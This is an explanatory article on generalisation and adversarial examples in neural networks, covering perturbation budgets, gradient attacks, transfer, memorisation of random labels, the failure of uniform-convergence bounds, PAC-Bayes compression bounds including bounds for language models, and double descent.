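# Generalisation and adversarial examples as unsolved problems in neural networks

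## What are generalisation and adversarial examples?

A neural network generalises when it performs well on inputs outside its training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Both pose unsolved problems. No accepted theory explains why large networks generalise as well as they do or predicts when they will stop, and networks still fail on adversarial examples more than a decade after researchers discovered them. Petersen and Zech (2024) include both among the field's basic puzzles in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. They note that networks predict accurately on unseen data where classical estimates give no reason to expect it, yet "sometimes fail spectacularly on specific, carefully crafted examples".

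### Training a classifier

Most research on both problems uses image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a small classifier might take a greyscale image of a handwritten digit from a standard collection called MNIST and return a digit from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and the network receives it as a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel.

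The network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function $\sigma$ to the sum, so its output is $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The digit classifier has two layers of 200 neurons each, followed by ten outputs, one per digit. Its label for an image is the digit with the largest output. Training changes only the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters. This network has about 199,000 of them.

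Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a given example. That number is the loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. It is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. Over $m$ training examples the average loss is

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

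Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope measures how fast the average loss changes as that parameter increases. At each step, the algorithm moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then recomputes the slopes.

A low training loss by itself is weak evidence that a network has learned well, since a network with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the error there. This test error estimates the error they care about, which is the average over everything that the source of the data could produce. The difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data is the generalisation gap. The digit classifier got none of its 60,000 training images wrong and 1.54% of the test images,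 a gap of 1.54 percentage points. Like most successful networks, it is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples, in this case more than three for every image.

Much of this research uses two larger image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars and deer. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with roughly 100 times as many pixels per image.

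### Three demands on a model

"Performs well on new inputs" can mean at least three things, and a model may satisfy one of them without satisfying the others.

The weakest requirement for generalisation is a low average error on in-distribution data, data drawn from the same distribution $D$ as the training data. That is, the expected loss on a random draw from $D$, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[L(\theta,x,y)]$, should be small. An ordinary test set measures this.

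A harder requirement is a low average error on data from a somewhat different distribution $D'$. This change in the data is called distribution shift, and even a small shift can matter. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could, including the image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop. A decade of tuning models to the old test images does not seem to explain the rest, because later models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that this was enough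 to cause the drop.

No one was trying to make those models fail. The most severe demand brings in an opponent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a small change to the formula for average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the opponent may make to an input. For each image, the opponent picks the permitted change that increases the loss the most, and the loss is averaged over these worst cases. The opponent is always allowed to leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss.

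An average also hides a security risk. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker who finds one input that causes a mistake can send it every time. A failure that almost never appears in random testing may therefore occur on every use.

### Defining and measuring an adversarial example

The stock illustration is a photograph of a panda, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses it. A network labels the photograph "panda", and then gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the class that a model predicts for image $x$, and suppose the prediction is correct. Then $x + d$ is an adversarial example if

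$$\|d\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+d) \ne f(x).$$

The perturbation $d$ is the list of changes to the pixels, and $\|d\|$ is its size. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size an attacker may use. Petersen and Zech add the condition that the correct answer must stay the same, so a person would still call $x + d$ a panda. Without this condition, painting a wombat over the panda would count as an attack if the budget were large enough.

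The size of a perturbation depends on the choice of norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single length. The two most common are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, $\max_i |d_i|$, and it does not limit how many values change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$. Serban, Poll and Visser explain in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) that the L2 norm stays small when many pixels change slightly and grows when a few change a lot.

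The standard L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, raising or lowering each independently by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 200, for example, can end up anywhere from 192 to 208.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted that budget along with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and a tighter L-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 budget lets an attacker change one colour value by 0.5, or all 3,072 by a little over 2/255 each. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to about 1.7.

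Researchers chose the budgets so that an altered image should keep its correct label, which is a weaker condition than the alteration being imperceptible, though it is commonly described that way. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection algorithms can pick out CIFAR-10 images altered by 8/255 almost perfectly. Goodfellow sees the budget as a convenience rather than a limit on what people can perceive, because an image close to a labelled one can safely be given the same label without asking people to label every attack. He calls this set-up a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and very hard for the defender to win. He prefers a broader definition of adversarial examples that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the alteration. There is no agreed definition, but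 most published measurements use the narrow one with a budget.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can try every permitted change, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible in practice. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they know and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and a better attack may later lower the figure.

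The attacks themselves reuse the machinery of training. Training holds the images fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. In projected gradient descent, a standard method, the attacker repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each colour value moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The operation $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

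### The discovery

Attacks on learning systems are older than the term "adversarial example". Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004 and 2005, when researchers got spam past simple linear filters by changing the text of the messages. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; open copy posted in 2017) extended the idea to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. Its method is similar to the one above. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score and pulls the sample back whenever it moves beyond a maximum distance from the original.

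Biggio and colleagues ran their realistic test on malware in PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their score was nearly flat around many of the malicious files and the attack had no slope to follow. When the researchers also made the files resemble typical harmless ones, far more of them got through.

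*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) appeared late in the same year and started the modern field. Its seven authors included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it. Goodfellow regards this discovery and Biggio's as concurrent, though Biggio's was published first. He thinks hardly anyone was interested in contrived mistakes before about 2013 because image classifiers still made so many ordinary ones.

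Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. For an image $x$ and a target label $l$, they wanted to minimise $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r) = l$, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label, and searched for a weight that gave a small change but still produced the target label. The method worked for every image they tried, on every network. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, which had transformed the ImageNet competition a year earlier, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255.

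The digit classifier described earlier comes from the same paper. An average distortion of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Larger random noise, at 0.1, caused no errors on those images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of them. An attacker therefore has to find the right direction for the change, since its size alone does not explain the failure. Simple linear classifiers in the same experiments also fell to zero accuracy, so the failure does not require a deep network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed this point against the common view that the flaw was peculiar to deep networks.

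Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised by transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they altered the test images until it got all of them wrong, then gave those altered images to the other two networks.

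| Altered images given to a network trained on the other half of the data | Error rate | Error rate with random noise of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the original network (about 0.06) | 5–8% | 2–3% |
| Same change, amplified to 0.1 | 22–50% | under 3% |

At the smallest distortion the effect is modest, since these networks already got about 2% of unaltered test images wrong. It is large when the change is amplified, and was almost total, at 96% to 98%, between the two networks that shared training data. Later work made transfer much more reliable. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who altered ImageNet photographs to fool four networks at once, then tested them on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of them correctly, although the changes were considerably larger than today's standard limits. Because of transfer,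 an attacker can often use a substitute network without knowing the target's parameters. Transfer also rules out the idea that adversarial examples come only from each network's accidental quirks.

### Why researchers study the two problems together

Standard training lowers the average loss on the training images. It doesn't directly optimise performance on new images, or on the worst image in the neighbourhood of a given one. In practice, networks trained this way do well on new images but fail on the worst nearby ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Croce and colleagues use for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, but its robust accuracy under an L2 budget of 0.5 is 0.00%. Special training methods can raise robust accuracy, but they have drawbacks.

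Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could be confused by images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The two are logically compatible because a camera would not produce a photograph with a computed perturbation added, so such an image lies outside the distribution that the test set samples. Petersen and Zech show that a classifier can be right on every input that the data source could supply and still have adversarial examples just outside that set. Even a complete theory of why networks do well on average could therefore leave their worst-case failures unexplained.

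## Why does standard learning theory fail to explain how large networks generalise?

The accepted theory of generalisation for small models is based on the idea that a model chosen from a small set of possible models is unlikely to fit a large amount of data by chance. Large networks are chosen from enormous sets, so the theory gives no guarantee that they will generalise.

### Counting the models

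A yes-or-no classifier that guesses at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 examples all correct. If someone tries one classifier and it gets a perfect score, it is probably better than guessing. But if they search through ten million classifiers that guess at random and keep the best, a perfect score is not evidence that the classifier is better than guessing, because about ten of them will get one by luck. With 50 examples instead of 20, the same search would almost never find a perfect score. The strength of the evidence from a perfect score therefore depends on the number of candidates relative to the amount of data.

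The finite-class bound makes this exact. Let $H$ be the model class, meaning every model that training could return, and let $|H|$ be the number of models in it. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of the $n$ training examples that model $h$ gets wrong, and $R(h)$ its error rate on new data from the same source. For one model chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $R(h)$ exceeds $\hat R(h)$ by $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one model in the class is then at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting that equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use as their starting point:

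$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the generalisation gap, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk, often 0.05, that the training set is unrepresentative and the bound fails. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for every model in $H$ at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces.

Now take a small version of Inception, an image classifier from Google, with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A computer typically stores each parameter in 32 bits, so the network has about 52.8 million bits and the class contains at most $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ models. Multiplying by $\ln 2$ gives $\ln|H| \approx 36.6$ million. The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3 and makes no difference. The bound is therefore

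$$\sqrt{\frac{36.6\text{ million}}{100{,}000}} \approx 19.$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that the gap is at most 19, or 1,900 percentage points, is vacuous.

The bound is non-vacuous only if it is below 1, which requires $\ln|H|$ to be under 100,000. A description of the network would then have to fit in about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, but the stored parameters take up 6.6 megabytes. Because the bound scales with the square root of $\ln|H|$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points would require a description 100 times shorter, about 180 bytes.

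Theorists have subtler measures of a class than the number of models in it. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the class can match random labels on a given set of inputs. Neither measure does much to explain why large networks generalise. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters, so 72 neurons in the first layer are enough to make the guarantee vacuous on MNIST. For the networks they trained on 55,000 digits, the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

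### Networks that memorise noise

The counting would be too pessimistic if gradient descent could reach only a tiny part of the class, and the networks it reached could not fit arbitrary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result, leaving the training settings unchanged. The labels no longer had anything to do with the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them.

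| Network (parameters) | True labels: test accuracy with regularisation | True labels: test accuracy without | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.65 million) | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (1.39 million) | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons (1.74 million) | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
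| One hidden layer of 512 neurons (1.21 million) | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised nearly all the random labels but scored only about 10% on the test images, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, again without retuning.

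Zhang and colleagues also kept the labels and altered the images. They scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, then scrambled each image differently, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted the training data perfectly each time. They fitted noise faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels. A network can evidently memorise the wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones.

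A common explanation for good generalisation had been regularisation, meaning additions to training that discourage memorising. Weight decay penalises large weights, data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of the images, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. In the regularised column of the table, Inception and AlexNet were trained with weight decay and random cropping, a form of augmentation, and the other two networks with weight decay alone. Regularisation improved test accuracy by at most about five points, and every network fitted at least 99.8% of the true training labels with or without it. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.84% with all three methods to 59.80% with none. That is a big loss in practice, but the accuracy was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorising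 either. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay.

These results rule out a whole family of bounds as explanations. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points when trained on random labels, and 14 points when trained on true labels without regularisation. A bound that depends only on the model class, the number of examples and $\delta$ has the same value in both cases. To be valid for random labels, that value must be at least 90 points, so no proof can tighten the bound enough to explain the gap of 14. Rademacher complexity also depends on the images, but not on their true labels, so it fails in the same way. Uniform stability, which measures how far the trained model could change if one training example were replaced, does not depend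 on the labels either, so it fails too. A successful explanation must use something that differs between the two runs, such as the labels or the particular network that training produced.

Memorising like this doesn't require an unusual network either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can match any labelling of $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

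### Counting only the networks that training finds

After these results, many theorists tried to narrow the class to networks like those gradient descent finds. A popular way was to measure the size of the weights, or their distance from their random starting values, and count only networks within that size or distance. But there was early evidence that a smaller weight norm did not always mean a lower test error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a linear method that fitted MNIST exactly with the smallest possible weights had a test error of 1.2% and a weight norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm to 390.

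Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how weight-based generalisation bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, stopping once the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images, but two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by 60% or more. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. This effect was worst when the network updated its weights after every image, and milder with larger batches.

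A bound that is too large could still help explain generalisation if it rose and fell with the error it bounds, but these bounds moved in the opposite direction. Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds. A uniform convergence bound requires that, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, every model in a class has nearly the same error on the training set as on new data. The finite-class bound is an example.

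To give the technique its best chance, they then considered only models that training produces and that have a test error below some tiny $\varepsilon$. They proved that in some settings the best possible uniform convergence bound is still at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is almost vacuous.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which gives each input a score and uses the sign of the score as the label. Each input has a short part that carries the signal and a very long part that is noise. Training adds up the training examples, so the weights contain the signal and a record of the noise in every example. On a new input, the signal pushes the score 4 units in the correct direction. The new noise is unrelated to the recorded noise and contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training example, the noise matches the recorded noise, which adds about 32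 more units in the correct direction.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and label the same, the noise contributes about $-32$ and the total becomes $-28$, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative.

Uniform convergence therefore cannot give a useful bound here. Every trained classifier has its own reversed set, on which its error is 100% although its error on new data is near zero. The bound may ignore a fraction $\delta$ of data sets, but it must ignore the same ones for all classifiers. To exclude every classifier's reversed set, it would have to ignore about half of all possible data sets, far more than $\delta$ allows. At least one classifier and its reversed set remain, so the bound must be at least as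 large as the gap between that classifier's two errors, which is nearly 100 percentage points.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in an ordinary two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that large networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training data. New data almost never lands in these irregularities, so they hardly affect test error, but a uniform convergence bound must include their effect. A chapter of Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), considers a less drastic explanation, that networks separate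 the classes by unusual margins only around their training data, and reports no strong evidence for it.

The 2019 title includes the word "may" because the proof covers particular constructed problems and does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The proof also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction. Existing techniques mostly produce bounds of this kind.

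### Bounds that are not vacuous

There is another way out. The finite-class proof gives each model an equal share of the permitted risk $\delta$, but the shares need not be equal. Suppose model $h$ gets the share $P(h)\delta$, where the numbers $P(h)$ add up to 1 and are fixed before anyone looks at the training data. The same steps then give

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

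The function $P$ is called a prior. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) includes a short proof. If $P$ gives every model an equal share, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $\ln|H|$ again. If $P$ instead favours models with short descriptions, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly $k\ln 2$ for a network that compresses to $k$ bits, however large the class is. The 18 kilobytes calculated above then become a practical target, because the guarantee starts to be informative if the trained network can be compressed below that size and still fit the training data.

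PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from a single network to a random one drawn from a distribution $Q$. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and $P$, which measures the information needed to get from the prior $P$ to $Q$. If many neighbouring settings of the weights work equally well, $Q$ can cover them all instead of specifying the weights precisely, which makes the divergence smaller.

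Dziugaite and Roy used this to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for overparameterised networks. They trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then added random noise to the weights and adjusted both to minimise the bound. For networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on error were between 16% and 22%, while the measured error was about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence rose from about 5,000 to about 201,000 and the bound was 135%, which is correctly vacuous. This kind of bound can therefore distinguish learning from memorising, unlike capacity bounds.

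Useful bounds are harder to obtain for photographs than for digits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet, but described them as "far from tight". It estimated that a sharp bound would require compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size its method achieved. Lotfi and colleagues got much closer in 2022. They trained networks along a limited number of random directions instead of adjusting every parameter freely, rounded the resulting numbers to a few values, and encoded them compactly. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. With 95% confidence, the error bounds were 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. Guessing would give 90% error on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet, so the bounds on those two datasets are better than chance but weak. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10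 labels, the bound rose to 100%.

The same paper also reports a much better CIFAR-10 figure, 16.6%, which Wilson, one of its co-authors, cites as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. To get this figure, the researchers train a network on part of the training data, treat the result as the prior, and calculate the bound on the rest. The 2022 paper explains that this weakens the result, because nearly all the learning takes place while constructing the prior, where the bound does not apply, and what remains is close to an ordinary check on held-out images. The 58.2% figure is therefore the right one for judging how much the theory explains.

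### Extending the bounds to language models

Researchers have since applied the method to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first such bounds, for models with up to nearly a billion parameters. Because they counted each document as one example, they had few examples and had to compress the models so severely that the models wrote ungrammatical text.

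*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats individual tokens as data points instead, using an inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding the parameters to a few bits each was enough to obtain non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that writes good text. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it covers fresh draws of the next token within the training passages but not new passages.

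*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 7 tokens. The bound allows the loss on fresh tokens to be 1.8 nats higher, equivalent to a choice among about 45, compared with 50,000 for a guess from the whole vocabulary. The real gap is tiny, so the bound is still loose, but it shrinks as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the parameters does less harm to larger models.

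Finzi and colleagues assume that language models are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the small Inception network had 33 parameters per training image. If each token counts as an example, a language model trained this way is not overparameterised, so a non-vacuous bound is less surprising than it would be for the image networks.

### How much of the mystery is left?

Wilson argues that these bounds settle the matter and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." In his view, the theory was available for decades, but people looked at the wrong part of it. He argues that the size of a model class does not matter if the learning method has a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones.

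Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers. It fits a simple curve to points from a simple curve, but uses the high powers to fit pure noise exactly. It can therefore both memorise and generalise, for reasons that are easy to understand. Wilson also repeats the partly randomised CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, and gets the same pattern. He gives a similar explanation for double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows.

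Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had found a precise formal measure by which large networks are simple. Compressed size is such a measure, and it separates networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones. Their experiment with random labels rules out explanations based on capacity alone, but not learning theory as a whole.

But the reply shows only that a trained network will generalise if it fits the data and compresses well. The bounds do not explain where a neural network's preference for compressible solutions comes from. Nobody wrote it in by hand, as Wilson did with his polynomial's preference for low powers. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger models seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues did not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise, and their bounds were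 better for smaller networks, although larger ones usually do better in practice. Wilson answers that newer bounds can improve with size, and the language-model results support him.

The image bounds also apply to a compressed network or one with noisy weights, not to the network that engineers would use. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the recorded noise leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but they proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original. Wilson objects that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the recent language-model bounds only require rounding the weights. This is a fair answer for LLaMA2-70B, but it is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the bound is far above the error of a good network.

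In *Position*, a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that most of the value of the 2022 compression bounds came from the compressed network's training error. This error was large and rose towards the test error as the training set grew. The complexity term, which is supposed to capture how hard the problem is, stayed almost flat as data increased and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of this flatness may come from the method itself, since the description length depends heavily on how many directions the researcher allows. Still, if the compressed network's errors make up most of the bound, its tightness is weak evidence that the theory has identified why the original network generalises.

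Other measures did worse in their tests. The path norm, a respected weight-based measure, fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1 when they switched a network from one common training algorithm to another, with little change in test error. A standard PAC-Bayes measure gave almost identical values for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, although they differed greatly in difficulty for the network.

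A held-out test set is enough to certify a trained network's error rate, without any of the bounds above. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. A theory of generalisation has to offer something a test set cannot, such as a reason for the result or a prediction made before training. The bounds above also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so even a perfect bound would give no assurance under distribution shift.

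Zhang and Louis find one bound that comes closer, from the PAC-Bayes family that Wilson defends. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which researchers can estimate from the architecture and the data without training the network. On two-class versions of the three image sets, the bound was close to the measured error, was higher for harder sets, and fell at a similar rate to the error as data was added. To calculate it, they had to approximate the network by an infinitely wide one, a Gaussian process that does not learn its own features from the data. The bound also does not account for the choice of training algorithm. Zhang and Louis say that one of the most important open questions is how, when and why real networks outperform that idealised version.

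## How far do newer explanations of generalisation go?

The compression bounds do not explain why training finds a network with a short description when so many others fit the same data equally well. Most newer work on generalisation tries to explain this, and much of it starts from linear regression, where the same puzzle is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Double descent

In the trade-off described in statistics textbooks, a model's test error first falls as the model grows, because it can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because it begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, continued the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit every training example exactly. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 MNIST digits, leaving the first layer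 at its random starting values and fitting only the second. As they added neurons, test error fell, then rose to a peak at about 10,000 neurons, where the classifier had no predictive ability. It then fell again, to below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. A fully trained two-layer network gave a similar curve, and so did random forests, which average many decision trees. Wilson traces the effect back to at least 1989.

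A regression with two data points is enough to reproduce it. Suppose the true rule is $y = s$, and a learner sees two noisy examples, $s = 3$ with $y = 4$ and $s = 4$ with $y = 3$. Each example also includes some weak inputs that are unrelated to $y$. The learner predicts $y$ as a weighted sum of all the inputs. If many sets of weights fit both examples exactly, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution.

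With no weak inputs, least squares sets the only weight, $w$, to $24/25 = 0.96$. If we add one weak input that happens to equal 1 in both examples, and call its weight $v$, an exact fit requires $3w + v = 4$ and $4w + v = 3$, so $w = -1$ and $v = 7$. The learner now fits both examples exactly, including the noise, but $w$ has the wrong sign.

In the next case, four weak inputs of size 0.5 replace that input. All four are positive in the first example, while two are positive and two are negative in the second. The minimum-norm solution puts a weight of $24/26 \approx 0.92$ on $s$, and weights of 0.27, 0.27, 0.96 and 0.96 on the weak inputs. The last row of the table has 10,000 weak inputs of size 0.01, arranged in the same way. The predictions are for a new example with $s = 5$ and random signs on the weak inputs.

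| Unknown weights | Weight on $s$ | Fits both examples? | Prediction (correct answer: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | No | 4.8 |
| 2 | −1 | Yes | 2 or −12 |
| 5 | 0.92 | Yes | 4.6, typically give or take 0.7 |
| 10,001 | 0.92 | Yes | 4.6, typically give or take 0.01 |

The weight on $s$ leaves errors of 1.23 and −0.69 on the two training examples, and the small contributions of the weak inputs add up to correct each error exactly. On a new example the signs are random, so these contributions mostly cancel, and they cancel better when there are more of them. The learner has memorised the noise in its weights on the weak inputs, where it has little effect on predictions for new examples.

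The good result depends on choosing the minimum-norm solution, not just on having spare unknowns. With five unknowns, the weights −1, 7, 7, 0 and 0 also fit both examples exactly, but they predict about as badly as the two-unknown solution.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Up to constant factors, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels adds

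$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

to the expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples, $k$ is the number of strong directions in the data and $R$ is an effective count of the weak ones. Overfitting is benign if there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples. This can be a narrow target. If the data have infinitely many directions and their variances follow a fixed power law, the variances must shrink at almost exactly one particular rate. Data with a large but finite number of directions meet the condition much more easily.

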